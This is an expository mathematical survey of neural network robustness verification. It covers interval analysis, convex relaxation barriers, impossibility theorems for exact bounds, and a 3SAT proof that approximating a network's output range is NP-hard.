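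Multiplying the input of a squashed activation $t$ by a large number $\mu$ turns its graph into a steep step at $x = 0$. Let $h$ be the grid spacing, and suppose $t$ is within $\theta$ of its limits, 0 and 1, outside the interval $[-D, D]$. If $\mu = 2D/h$, then $t(\mu x)$ is within $\theta$ of 0 or 1 whenever $|x| \ge h/2$. For the sigmoid with $\theta = 0.01$, $D$ is about 4.6, so a grid spacing of 0.1 needs $\mu \approx 92$.

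The difference between two steps gives an approximate indicator of the interval $[a, b]$, a function close to 1 inside the interval and close to 0 away from it:

$$I(x) = t\big(\mu(x - a + \tfrac{h}{2})\big) - t\big(\mu(x - b - \tfrac{h}{2})\big)$$

On any box inside $[a, b]$, the interval bounds of $I$ lie between $1 - 2\theta$ and 1. On any box at least $h$ away from $[a, b]$, they lie between $-\theta$ and $\theta$, because both steps are close to 0 or both are close to 1. Interval analysis treats the two steps as independent, as it did with the two terms of $n_1$, but this widens the bounds very little when each step is nearly constant.

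For a box $G$ with $m$ coordinates, Wang and colleagues add up the indicators $I_i$ of its sides and apply one more step:

$$N_G(x) = t\Big(\mu\Big(\sum_{i=1}^m \big(I_i(x_i) - (1 - 2\theta)\big) + \tfrac{h}{2}\Big)\Big)$$

Inside $G$, every term of the sum is positive. If the input is more than one grid step outside $G$ in some coordinate, that coordinate's term is below $3\theta - 1$ and each other term is at most $2\theta$. The sum is then below $(2m + 1)\theta - 1$, which is at most $-\tfrac12$ when $\theta \le 1/(4m + 2)$. A single sum therefore replaces the successive minima of the ReLU construction.

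The newer construction also needs fewer neurons. Each indicator uses two activations per coordinate and one at the end, or $2m + 1$. Each activation is a squashed ReLU, which consists of two ReLUs, so an indicator needs $4m + 2$ ReLUs. Wang and colleagues count $10m - 3$ for the bump of Baader and colleagues. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, that is 3,138 ReLUs per indicator instead of 7,837. Baader and colleagues count only $6m - 1$ for their own bump, or 4,703 for MNIST. The two figures agree if Wang and colleagues count four ReLUs per minimum and Baader and colleagues count two. Two are enough if the network can pass on the sum $x + y$ without a ReLU. The newer construction always has four layers, while the depth of the older one grows with the logarithm of $m$.

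The slices have to be thinner, however, with a height of $\delta/3$ instead of $\delta/2$. As before, each end of the interval can lose two slices. The shortfalls $\theta$ also accumulate across all the slices, and Wang and colleagues choose $\theta$ small enough that their sum is at most one slice height. The error at each end is therefore at most three slice heights, which equals the permitted error $\delta$.

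### Provably robust classifiers

In 2018, the best network trained for interval analysis classified 49.49% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 32.04% for $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Baader and colleagues compare this with more than 95% accuracy for ordinary networks, and they ask whether interval analysis itself imposes a limit. The theorem gives a partial answer, which Wang and colleagues state as a corollary.

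Let $f$ be a continuous function that assigns an input to one class if $f(x) < 0.5$ and to another if $f(x) \ge 0.5$. Take a finite set $X$ of inputs, such as a test set. Suppose that $f$ is locally robust at each of them for some $\varepsilon$, and that it never equals 0.5 on the boxes of radius $\varepsilon$ around them. The margin is

$$\delta' = \min |f(z) - 0.5|$$

taken over all points $z$ in the boxes. It is positive because finitely many closed boxes form a compact set, on which a continuous function attains its minimum.

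Let $N$ be a network that satisfies the interval theorem for $f$ with some $\delta < \delta'$. If $f$ is below 0.5 on one of the boxes $B$, it is at most $0.5 - \delta'$ there. The upper bound of $N^{\#}(B)$ is then at most $0.5 - \delta' + \delta$, which is below 0.5. The same argument applies to the other class. So $N$ assigns the same class as $f$ on all of $X$, and interval analysis proves that $N$ is robust at every input in $X$. For example, if $f$ stays below 0.4 or above 0.6 on each box, the margin is 0.1, and $\delta = 0.09$ is small enough.

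Wang and colleagues do not require $X$ to be finite in their statement, but the margin can vanish when $X$ is infinite. Suppose $f(x) = x$ and $X$ contains every input just above $0.5 + \varepsilon$. The boxes around these inputs exclude 0.5 but come arbitrarily close to it, so no positive $\delta$ is small enough for all of them.

With more than two classes, the separate bounds on the scores can overlap even if the same class always wins. Wang and colleagues therefore change the target function, keeping the size of the winning score and setting all the others to zero. If the winning score is always at least $\delta'$, a network with $\delta < \delta'/2$ gives the winner a lower bound above $\delta'/2$ and every other class an upper bound below it. They say the new target is continuous whenever $f$ is, but it can jump at a decision boundary, where the winning class changes. The argument still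 works if we apply the theorem only to the boxes around the inputs in $X$, since the winner never changes within a box.

The corollary assumes that a robust $f$ exists. If two inputs of different classes differ by less than $2\varepsilon$ in every coordinate, their boxes overlap, so no function can be robust and correct at both. For any finished network, interval analysis can still fail to prove some true properties, as a three-point example in the next section shows.

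Baader and colleagues note that a trained network is itself a continuous function. They conclude that another network exists that is just as accurate, and that interval analysis can certify this network wherever a complete verifier can certify the original. If training does not find it, either the architecture was too small or the optimisation failed. But the networks in these proofs are enormous, so every network that anyone could build may be too small.

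### The size of the construction

On a grid with spacing $1/M$ over $[0, 1]^m$, there are $M + 1$ grid points along each coordinate. A side of a grid box with nonzero width is a choice of two of them, which gives $M(M + 1)/2$ possibilities. The number of grid boxes is therefore

$$\left(\frac{M(M + 1)}{2}\right)^{m}$$

The table gives the values for $M = 10$. The last column assumes that every grid box gets its own indicator with $4m + 2$ ReLUs.

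| Inputs | Cells | Grid boxes | ReLUs for one slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 55 | 330 |
| 2 | 100 | 3,025 | 30,250 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 166,375 | about 2.3 million |
| 10 | $10^{10}$ | about $2.5 \times 10^{17}$ | about $10^{19}$ |

With ten inputs, there are about 25 million times as many grid boxes as cells. The construction needs these extra boxes to give exact bounds on boxes that span several cells. The grid is still coarse. For a function with Lipschitz constant 1, $M = 10$ only allows $\delta = 0.2$ in the construction of Baader and colleagues. Halving $\delta$ doubles $M$, which multiplies the number of grid boxes in ten dimensions by about 660,000. Wang and colleagues (POPL 2022) also describe their proof as exponential in the size of the domain.

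With smooth activations, many indicators that should be 0 each contribute up to $\theta$, so Wang and colleagues also require $\theta$ to be at most one divided by four times the number of grid boxes. With ten inputs and $M = 10$, this limit is about $10^{-18}$. The sigmoid approaches its limits exponentially fast, so $D \approx 41$ is enough. Softsign, $x/(1 + |x|)$, is also squashable, but it approaches its limits so slowly that $D$ would have to be about $5 \times 10^{17}$. Standard double-precision arithmetic cannot distinguish $1 - 10^{-18}$ from 1, and a later section covers how rounding affects the theorem.

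The table overstates the number of indicators needed, since a slice needs them only where $f$ is high enough. We can also omit any grid box that lies inside another in the same slice, because the larger box's bump already returns $[1, 1]$ there. Neither paper does this. For $-x^3 + 3x$, doing so leaves at most two boxes per slice, one near $x = -2$ and one around $x = 1$.

With more inputs, the saving is large but still leaves too many boxes to be practical. Suppose that $f$ is high exactly where $x_1 + \dots + x_m \le 1$, a region with one slanted side. For $M = 10$ and ten inputs, the construction of Baader and colleagues needs 48,620 grid boxes, none of which lies inside another. For an MNIST digit, it needs more than $10^{20}$. Another construction might do better on this region, but under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method works for every function, for reasons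 given in a later section.

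## What can no network achieve under interval analysis or convex relaxation?

The existence theorem allows interval bounds to be off by $\delta$ at each end. A larger network can make $\delta$ as small as we like, but no network can eliminate the error under interval analysis, even for a function as simple as $1 - |x|$. Tighter relaxations give exact bounds for more functions, but each of them gives inexact bounds on some simple network.

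### Three points on a line

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three inputs on a line, with −2 and 2 in the negative class and 0 in the positive class. The sign of the network's single output decides the class. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so the largest boxes of equal radius that fit around them without overlapping are $[-3, -1]$, $[-1, 1]$ and $[1, 3]$, which touch at −1 and 1.

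A network is completely provably robust on this task if interval analysis proves the right sign on the box of radius $\varepsilon$ around each point, for every $\varepsilon < 1$. The definition excludes radius 1 because the point −1 would then have to belong to both classes.

The function $1 - |x|$ has the right sign on all these boxes, and a network with two ReLUs computes it:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

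On $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$ the network's true range is $[1 - \varepsilon, 1]$, which is positive for every $\varepsilon < 1$. Interval analysis gives each ReLU the bounds $[0, \varepsilon]$ and returns $[1 - 2\varepsilon, 1]$, so it proves the output positive only for $\varepsilon < 0.5$. Other networks allow proofs for $\varepsilon$ closer to 1, but Mirman and colleagues prove that no ReLU network of any size or shape is completely provably robust on these three points.

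### Why every network fails

A network that succeeded would be negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right, so $f(-1) = 0$ by continuity, and likewise $f(1) = 0$. The key theorem is that if a network takes the same value at two points, its interval bounds on some box strictly between them contain that value. So for some $r < 1$ the bounds on $[-r, r]$ contain 0, and the proof fails at radius $r$.

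Mirman and colleagues prove the theorem by induction on the operations of the network. For two points on a line, the induction reduces to one claim. Suppose a node has the value $p$ when the input is −1 and $q$ when the input is 1. Then for every $s$ strictly between 0 and 1, the weighted average

$$(1 - s)\,p + s\,q$$

lies within the node's interval bounds on $[-r, r]$ for some $r < 1$. We can check this for each operation.

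1. At the input, the average is $-1 + 2s$, which lies strictly between −1 and 1.
2. Constants, multiplication by a constant and addition all preserve weighted averages. For a sum, we use the larger of the two values of $r$.
3. For a ReLU, let $p'$ and $q'$ be the values that enter it. If neither is negative, the ReLU changes nothing. If neither is positive, it turns every average of them into 0, which is also the average of its two outputs.
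4. If $p' < 0 < q'$, the ReLU's outputs are 0 and $q'$. Their average $s q'$ lies strictly between $p'$ and $q'$, so it is also a weighted average of $p'$ and $q'$, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The case $q' < 0 < p'$ is the same with the points exchanged.

At the output, $p$ and $q$ are both 0, so their average is 0.

According to Mirman and colleagues, the theorems extend to every bounded activation that is monotone (never switches between increasing and decreasing), but not to all activations. If the network could use $|x|$ as an activation, with the exact rule that sends $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$ to $[0, \varepsilon]$, the bounds for $1 - |x|$ would be $[1 - \varepsilon, 1]$ and the proof would work at every radius below 1. In preliminary experiments, however, such activations did not make networks easier to train or verify.

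### Choosing the radius first

The impossibility depends on one network having to work for every radius below 1. If we choose the radius first, four ReLUs are enough. For a small $h > 0$, the function

$$s_c(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{x - c + h}{2h}\Big)\Big)$$

is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between $c - h$ and $c + h$. Like the nested ramp in the previous section, it has exact interval bounds. Now let

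$$f(x) = 2 s_{-1}(x) - 2 s_1(x) - 1$$

Both ramps are constant on the box of radius $1 - h$ around each of the three points, so interval analysis returns exactly −1, 1 and −1. With $h = 0.01$, this proves robustness at radius 0.99.

The same network fails at radius 0.995. Each ramp varies over part of $[-0.995, 0.995]$, and the computed lower bound drops to 0, although the output is never below 0.5 on that interval. A smaller $h$ moves the failure closer to radius 1 but never removes it, and it also makes the ramps steeper, since their slope is $1/(2h)$.

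The existence theorem has the same limitation, so the two theorems are compatible. As before, $\delta$ must be smaller than the function's margin on the boxes, which is $1 - \varepsilon$ for $1 - |x|$ at radius $\varepsilon$. For any fixed $\varepsilon < 1$, a small enough $\delta$ works, but the margin shrinks to 0 as $\varepsilon$ approaches 1, so no single $\delta$ works for every radius below 1.

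Robustness benchmarks also fix the radius $\varepsilon$ first, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and certified accuracy counts only proofs at that radius. As long as boxes of different classes stay apart, the three-point theorem is no obstacle. Complete provability would matter for a specification whose regions touch, for example if a valve must be open whenever the temperature is between two limits and shut whenever it is outside them. Allowing a small tolerance at each limit leaves a gap between the regions.

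Mirman and colleagues present their result as an explanation of why certified accuracy lags so far behind ordinary accuracy. I'm less convinced by this explanation, since the obstacle disappears at any fixed radius that leaves a gap between the classes. Network size and training difficulty could still explain the lag.

### One hidden layer

A second theorem by Mirman and colleagues fixes the radius but restricts the depth. It concerns $k$ points on a line, each 2 apart, whose classes alternate. The network must output exactly 1 or −1 at the points themselves, and interval analysis must prove the right sign on the box of radius $\alpha$ around each one, where $0 < \alpha \le 1$. No ReLU network with one hidden layer can do this if

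$$k \ge \lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$$

This rules out nine points for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 25 points for $\alpha = 0.1$.

This happens because a one-hidden-layer network is a sum of ReLUs, and each ReLU, once on, stays on all the way to the left or right. To fall from 1 to −1 over a distance of 2, the network must have a slope of −1 or less somewhere, and to rise back it must have a slope of 1 or more. Each turn therefore needs ReLUs whose slopes add up to at least 2 in magnitude. Further along the line, ReLUs from different turns largely cancel in the output, but interval analysis treats them as independent, so the widths they add to the bounds accumulate.

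Counting the turns makes this precise. Without the first and last gaps between points, $k - 3$ gaps remain. They contain $k - 4$ turns, so the slopes of the ReLUs responsible add up to at least $2(k - 4)$ in magnitude. At least half of this total belongs to ReLUs that are on at the same end of the line. On the box around the outermost point at that end, these ReLUs push the bounds at least $\alpha(k - 4)$ below and above the output there, which is 1 or −1. The bounds therefore contain 0 once $\alpha(k - 4) \ge 1$. For $\alpha = 0.5$, six points are enough, so this argument gives a slightly stronger result than the theorem. The original proof tracks the same accumulated slopes by induction.

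The condition that the outputs are exactly 1 or −1 matters more than it might seem. Consider the network

$$3 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1) + 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 2) - 24\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 4) + 72\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 6) - \dots$$

The network's outputs at 0, 2, 4 and 6 are 1, −3, 9 and −27. On every box of radius 0.25 around these points, its interval bounds have the right sign. Around 4, for example, they are $[0.5, 11.5]$. The pattern continues for any number of points, whereas the theorem rules out 13 points at this radius if the outputs must be 1 or −1. But the outputs triple in absolute value from each point to the next, and the twentieth exceeds a billion in absolute value. The theorem therefore limits networks whose outputs stay on the same scale.

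A second hidden layer removes the limit. We put one steep ramp $s_c$ in each gap and add the ramps with alternating signs. Every ramp is constant on every box, so the bounds are exact for any number of points and any $\alpha < 1$. Nine points take eight ramps, or 16 ReLUs. One hidden layer is enough to compute a robust classifier for any finite set of labelled points on a line, and Mirman and colleagues construct one explicitly. We need the second layer only so that interval analysis can prove the robustness.

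### Which functions allow exact bounds

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) extends the question to tighter analyses. It requires the network to equal the target function exactly, and its bounds to equal the true range on every box. The target must therefore be continuous and piecewise linear, because ReLU networks compute only such functions. The table shows which of these functions have such a network. "Open" marks cases the paper leaves unresolved.

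| Inputs | Analysis | All | Monotone | Convex | Monotone and convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Intervals | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| One | Linear bounds, lower slope always 0 | Open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One | Linear bounds, lower slope always 1 | Open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One | Triangle | Open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One | All ReLUs of a layer together | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several | Triangle | No | No | No | No |

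"Yes" means that every function in the class has a suitable network, and "No" means that at least one does not.

In the first row, an increasing function is a constant plus a sum of ramps. All the ramps are lowest at the left end of a box and highest at the right end, so adding their bounds gives the exact range of the sum. A continuous function that is not monotone takes the same value at two points and stays strictly above or strictly below it in between. By the argument for the three points, the interval bounds on some box between these two points still contain that value, so the bounds are not exact.

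Even when a function allows exact bounds, whether a relaxation finds them can depend on the network that computes the function. For example, fixed slopes gave exact bounds for only one of the two earlier networks that compute the distance between $x_1$ and $x_2$, while the triangle relaxation was exact for both. More generally, we can build a convex function with $m$ kinks from a linear function and one ReLU per kink. Each ReLU can open to the left or to the right, which gives $2^m$ networks. The triangle relaxation is exact for all of them, while slope 0 is exact for only one network of its kind. Baader, Müller and colleagues suggest that training with tighter relaxations could therefore find better networks, if researchers can solve the harder optimisation problem.

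### The maximum of two numbers

The last row of the table rests on a single function, the maximum of two inputs:

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

On the unit square, the triangle's upper line gives

$$x_2 + \frac{(x_1 - x_2) + 1}{2} = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + 1}{2}$$

which reaches 1.5 at $(1, 1)$, although the maximum never exceeds 1. On a smaller square of side $s$ with its diagonal on the line $x_1 = x_2$, the upper bound is too high by $s/2$.

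Clipping the network's output at 1 repairs the bound on the unit square, but Baader, Müller and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network that computes the maximum has exact triangle bounds on every box. A finite network has finitely many linear pieces, so the diagonal contains a point around which each ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on the diagonal. Near this point, they reduce the network to $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ through steps that never loosen the bounds. The simplified network's bounds still overestimate the maximum on small squares around the point, so the original network's bounds must do so too.

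This is surprising because the exact range is easy to find by hand. The maximum never decreases when an input grows, so it takes its least and greatest values on a box at two opposite corners. The result is consistent with the existence theorem because that theorem's network only approximates the maximum.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Before this theorem, researchers knew from experiments that the triangle relaxation was a bottleneck. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that a large family of fast verifiers, including zonotopes, CROWN and DeepPoly, approximate the same optimisation problem, which gives each unstable ReLU its own triangle. No method in the family can give a tighter bound than the exact solution, hence the "barrier" in the title. The paper also proves that the dual problem, which searches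 for the best bound directly, has the same optimum.

Fast methods solve the problem only approximately, so an exact solution might have given much better bounds. To test this, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs for every neuron, using more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives their results for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, trained on MNIST in three ways. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies after some permitted change.

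| Training | ε | Lower bound from attack | Bounds from exact solver | Upper bound from best triangle relaxation | Upper bound from fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| For certification | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

The exact solver had an hour per problem and often ran out of time on the first two networks, so it gives only a range for the share of images that can fail. On the second network, it proved that at most 34.4% of images can fail, while the best triangle relaxation could not rule out failure for 61.6%. So for at least 27% of images, the network was robust but no method in the family could prove it. For the network trained for certification, the relaxation's bound was less than three percentage points above the true value. The barrier therefore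 depends heavily on how the network was trained, and Salman and colleagues point out that training methods may still produce networks with accurate bounds.

Verifiers have since passed the barrier in several ways. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), Tjandraatmadja and colleagues still relax one ReLU at a time, but relate its output to all the inputs of the affine operation before it. A triangle for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ depends only on the difference $x_1 - x_2$. On the unit square, however, we also have

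$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \le 1 - x_2$$

and adding $x_2$ to both sides shows at once that the maximum is at most 1. With inequalities of this kind, their fast algorithm verified more than the best possible method behind the barrier. Semidefinite programming and branch and bound can also pass it.

### Relaxing several neurons together

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that a verifier cannot avoid the barrier just by relaxing larger groups of neurons together. Without splitting, no such relaxation is exact for all networks. The tightest relaxation that handles one layer at a time replaces the layer's possible inputs and outputs with their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. It is exact for one hidden layer but can be inexact for two.

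A simplified version of their construction shows why. Let

$$f(x) = 2|x| + 2\,\big|\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \tfrac12\big|$$

for $x$ in $[-1, 1]$. The true minimum is 1. A network can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ in its first hidden layer, pass $x$ along unchanged, and compute the absolute values in its second. The possible pairs $(x, \mathrm{ReLU}(x))$ form a bent line from $(-1, 0)$ through $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. Their convex hull is a triangle, and it contains the point $(0, \tfrac12)$, which no input produces. At this point both absolute values are 0. The second layer's constraints must hold for everything in the triangle, so they can't exclude the point, and the computed lower bound is at most 0. Multiplying the output by 1,000 makes the error at least 1,000.

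Relaxing several consecutive layers together would fix this example, but it doesn't help in general. Suppose a verifier can handle any 99% of a network's layers jointly. Between the network's two parts, we can insert layers that just copy their inputs, until no group of layers the verifier handles covers both parts. These layers don't change the function, but the error returns. Mao and colleagues prove this for every fixed share below 100%, and extend it to sigmoid and tanh. For ReLU networks, they also show that the computed interval can be any number of times wider than the true one. They checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean. Only the convex hull of the whole network is always exact, and *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* notes that computing it is no easier than the original verification problem.

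### What restores precision

Mao and colleagues give two ways to get exact bounds again. The first is to rewrite the network. If $m$ and $n$ are the least and greatest outputs on the input region, we can append

$$m + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - m) - \mathrm{ReLU}(y - n)$$

to the output $y$. This leaves all outputs on the region unchanged, and relaxing the two new ReLUs together gives exactly $[m, n]$. But we would have to know $m$ and $n$ already, which is what the verifier was supposed to find, so Mao and colleagues do not offer this as a practical method.

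They present the result as an advantage over single-neuron relaxations, which cannot be exact for the maximum. However, the rewritten network only has to be exact on one region, while the theorem about the maximum concerns every box. On a single box, even interval analysis is exact if we nest the two ReLUs:

$$m + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(n - m - \mathrm{ReLU}(n - y)\big)$$

A fairer comparison uses the maximum of two numbers, which the network $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ computes with one hidden layer. The joint relaxation of that layer is therefore exact on every box, while no network that computes the maximum has this property under the triangle relaxation.

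The second way is to split the input region. The joint relaxation is exact on any part where the possible values at every layer form a convex set. In the example with the two absolute values, splitting at $x = 0$ is enough because it divides the bent line into two straight ones.

Joint relaxations can require splitting the input set into far fewer parts than single-neuron relaxations do. For a network that computes the maximum of $d$ inputs by repeated pairwise comparison, the joint relaxation needs no splitting on the unit cube. A method that splits until every ReLU is stable needs $2^{d-1}$ parts, or 512 for ten inputs. Real verifiers can stop splitting as soon as the bounds prove the property, so the difference may be smaller in practice. Computing convex hulls for wide layers also takes a lot of computation, and Mao and colleagues leave a practical algorithm to future work.

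## How hard is it to compute or approximate the output range?

Wang and colleagues prove that even estimating a network's output range is hard, so there is very unlikely to be a fast way to convert every network into one with tight interval bounds. Such a conversion would let us quickly estimate the output range of any network, because interval analysis takes little longer than running the network.

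### The range approximation problem

Let $N$ be a network with $m$ inputs and one output, all between 0 and 1. Let $l$ and $u$ be its least and greatest outputs on the whole input box $[0,1]^m$. For a tolerance $\delta > 0$, the range approximation problem asks for an interval $[a, b]$ with

$$[\,l + \delta,\; u - \delta\,] \subseteq [a, b] \subseteq [\,l - \delta,\; u + \delta\,]$$

The same condition appears in the interval theorem, where it must hold for any continuous function and on every box. Here the target is already a network, there is only one box, and we can use any method to find $a$ and $b$.

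If $\delta \ge \tfrac12$, the answer $[\tfrac12, \tfrac12]$ is correct for every network, so we can give it without examining the network. Since $l$ and $u$ lie between 0 and 1, $l - \delta$ is at most $\tfrac12$, $u + \delta$ is at least $\tfrac12$, and the set on the left is empty or contains only $\tfrac12$.

If $\delta < \tfrac12$, the problem is NP-hard and coNP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the length of the question. In coNP, every "no" has such a proof. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every question in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists (the conjecture $P \neq NP$).

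Many NP-hard optimisation problems become easy if we accept an approximate answer. Wang and colleagues therefore find it surprising that approximating the output range has no intermediate case between trivial and NP-hard. It is NP-hard to approximate the range to within 0.49, just as it is to within 0.01.

### Turning a formula into a network

The proof of NP-hardness starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which contains three literals. A literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The question is whether some choice of truth values makes at least one literal true in every clause. Wang and colleagues use this example:

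$$(X_1 \lor \neg X_2 \lor X_3) \land (\neg X_1 \lor X_2 \lor X_4)$$

Each clause fails for two of the 16 possible assignments, and no assignment makes both fail, so 12 assignments satisfy the formula. But the number of assignments doubles with each new variable, and nobody knows a method that is fast on all large formulas.

The network has one input $x_i$ for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, but its inputs can also be fractions. Wang and colleagues handle fractional inputs with three kinds of unit, which they can build from any squashable activation. For ReLU, we can use the ramp from the previous section, which consists of two nested ReLUs. Let $r_{p,q}$ be the ramp that rises from 0 at $p$ to 1 at $q$ and is constant on either side.

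1. A literal has the value $x_i$, or $1 - x_i$ if it is negated. The literal unit applies $-0.1 + 0.6\, r_{0.6,\,0.7}$ to this value. It returns 0.5 for values of at least 0.7 and −0.1 for values of at most 0.6.
2. The clause unit adds its three literal outputs and applies $-1 + 1.5\, r_{0,\,0.1}$. It returns 0.5 if the sum is at least 0.1 and −1 if the sum is at most 0.
3. The conjunction unit adds the clause outputs and applies $r_{0,\,0.5}$, so the network returns 1 if this sum is at least 0.5 and 0 if it is at most 0.

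| Input $(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4)$ | Sums of literal outputs | Clause outputs | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | −0.3 and 0.9 | −1 and 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | −0.3 and −0.3 | −1 and −1 | 0 |

For a formula with $k$ clauses, we replace the factor 1.5 by $1 + 1/k$, so that a satisfied clause contributes $1/k$. The network then has $8k + 2$ ReLUs, or about 8,000 for a formula with 1,000 clauses, so it takes very little time to build.

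### The gap in the maximum

If a formula is satisfiable, its network reaches the output 1. Under a satisfying assignment, at least one literal in each clause contributes 0.5 and the others contribute at least −0.1 each. Every clause sum is therefore at least 0.3, so every clause returns $1/k$ and the clause outputs add up to 1.

If a formula is unsatisfiable, its network returns 0 at every input, including fractional ones. To see why, suppose some input gave a positive output.

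1. The clause outputs would have a positive sum, so none of them could be −1, because the other $k - 1$ clauses contribute at most $(k-1)/k$ in total.
2. Every clause would then have a positive sum of literal outputs. At least one of its literals would have a value above 0.6, since three lower values give −0.3.
3. Call $X_i$ true if $x_i > 0.6$ and false otherwise. This makes every literal with a value above 0.6 true. For a negated literal, $1 - x_i > 0.6$ means that $x_i < 0.4$, so $X_i$ is false. The assignment would satisfy the whole formula, which is a contradiction.

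The threshold has to be above one half. If literals with a value of 0.4 counted as true, an input of 0.5 would make both $X_i$ and $\neg X_i$ true, and even a contradictory formula could output 1.

An approximate range is enough to decide whether the formula is satisfiable. The network returns 0 when all its inputs are 0.5, so $l = 0$ for every formula. If the formula is satisfiable, the range is $[0, 1]$, and $b$ must be at least $1 - \delta$, which is above $\tfrac12$. If it is unsatisfiable, the only output is 0, and $b$ can be at most $\delta$, which is below $\tfrac12$. Activations such as the sigmoid never reach their limits, so the gap between the two cases is smaller. Wang and colleagues choose the units so that the maximum is above $\tfrac12 + \delta$ for satisfiable formulas and at most $\tfrac12 - \delta$ for unsatisfiable ones.

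Interval analysis returns $[0, 1]$ for each of these ReLU networks, whether or not the formula is satisfiable. The bounds of each ramp are exact, but a variable can occur in several clauses, and interval analysis treats each occurrence as independent, so $X_1$ can be true in one clause and false in another. The same error makes the bounds for $x + (-x)$ too wide, but a general method for removing it from these networks would have to solve 3SAT.

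To prove coNP-hardness, Wang and colleagues use a similar network whose minimum is high exactly when a formula is true under every assignment. Our ReLU network $N$ gives a shorter proof, because $1 - N$ equals 1 everywhere exactly when the original formula is unsatisfiable, which means its negation is true under every assignment.

### How much harder it could be

Hardness results only give a lower limit on a problem's difficulty. For an upper limit, Wang and colleagues assume that the network runs in polynomial time and that its inputs have finite precision. They then write the claim that the exact range is $[a, b]$ as

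$$\exists x, y\;\; \forall z:\quad N(x) = a,\;\; N(y) = b,\;\; a \le N(z) \le b$$

$\Sigma_2$ contains questions of the form "there is something such that, for everything, a quick check succeeds", and $\Pi_2$ contains those with the two quantifiers in the opposite order. The condition on $z$ does not involve $x$ or $y$, so the order makes no difference and the question belongs to both classes.

Wang and colleagues define $\Delta_2$ as the intersection of $\Sigma_2$ and $\Pi_2$. They call range approximation "$\Delta_2$-intermediate" because it lies in this intersection and is at least as hard as every problem in NP and coNP. Textbooks usually define $\Delta_2$ as the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with an oracle that decides any NP problem in one step. This class is contained in the intersection, but it is not known whether the two are equal.

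Range approximation also fits the usual definition, because we can approximate the range by binary search. We first ask whether any input gives an output of at least $\tfrac12$, then ask the same about $\tfrac14$ or $\tfrac34$, depending on the answer, and so on. Six questions place $u$ in an interval of width $1/64$, whose midpoint is within 0.01 of $u$, and another six do the same for $l$. A complete verifier can answer each question, so range approximation with $\delta = 0.01$ takes 12 verification queries.

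Wang and colleagues describe the problem as strictly harder than NP-complete problems, assuming that NP does not contain coNP. NP-complete problems are the NP-hard problems that belong to NP. The description is correct as a statement about complexity classes, but it makes little difference when looking for an algorithm, because a fast algorithm for 3SAT would also give a fast one for range approximation.

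### What follows for building networks

Unless $P = NP$, no polynomial-time procedure can turn every ReLU network into another whose interval bounds are within some $\delta < \tfrac12$ of the first network's range. With such a procedure, we could solve 3SAT in polynomial time by building the network for a formula, converting it, running interval analysis once on the whole input box and comparing the upper bound with $\tfrac12$. The same argument applies to any bound computable in polynomial time, so using a richer abstract domain with such bounds doesn't help. Starting with a network that is accurate at every single input doesn't help either.

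The theorem limits how quickly we can find a network with tight bounds, but it does not imply that every such network must be large. For an unsatisfiable formula, the network that always returns 0 has exact bounds on every box, but it is hard to find out that the formula is unsatisfiable.

A variant of the reduction suggests that some functions have no small network with tight bounds. We can build a ReLU network of moderate size that evaluates a formula, with the formula encoded in one group of inputs and the truth values in another. Suppose a network of polynomial size, counting the digits of its weights, computed the same function with tight interval bounds on every box. We could then fix the first group of inputs to any formula, let the second range over $[0, 1]$, and decide whether the formula is satisfiable with one interval pass. The same small network would work for every formula of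 a given length. Complexity theorists consider this very unlikely, although ruling it out requires a stronger assumption than $P \neq NP$.

The theorem also doesn't establish how hard the problem is for typical networks, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Modern 3SAT solvers handle many formulas with thousands of variables, even though 3SAT is NP-hard. Trained networks are not constructed from 3SAT formulas, and the best verifiers solve most competition problems.

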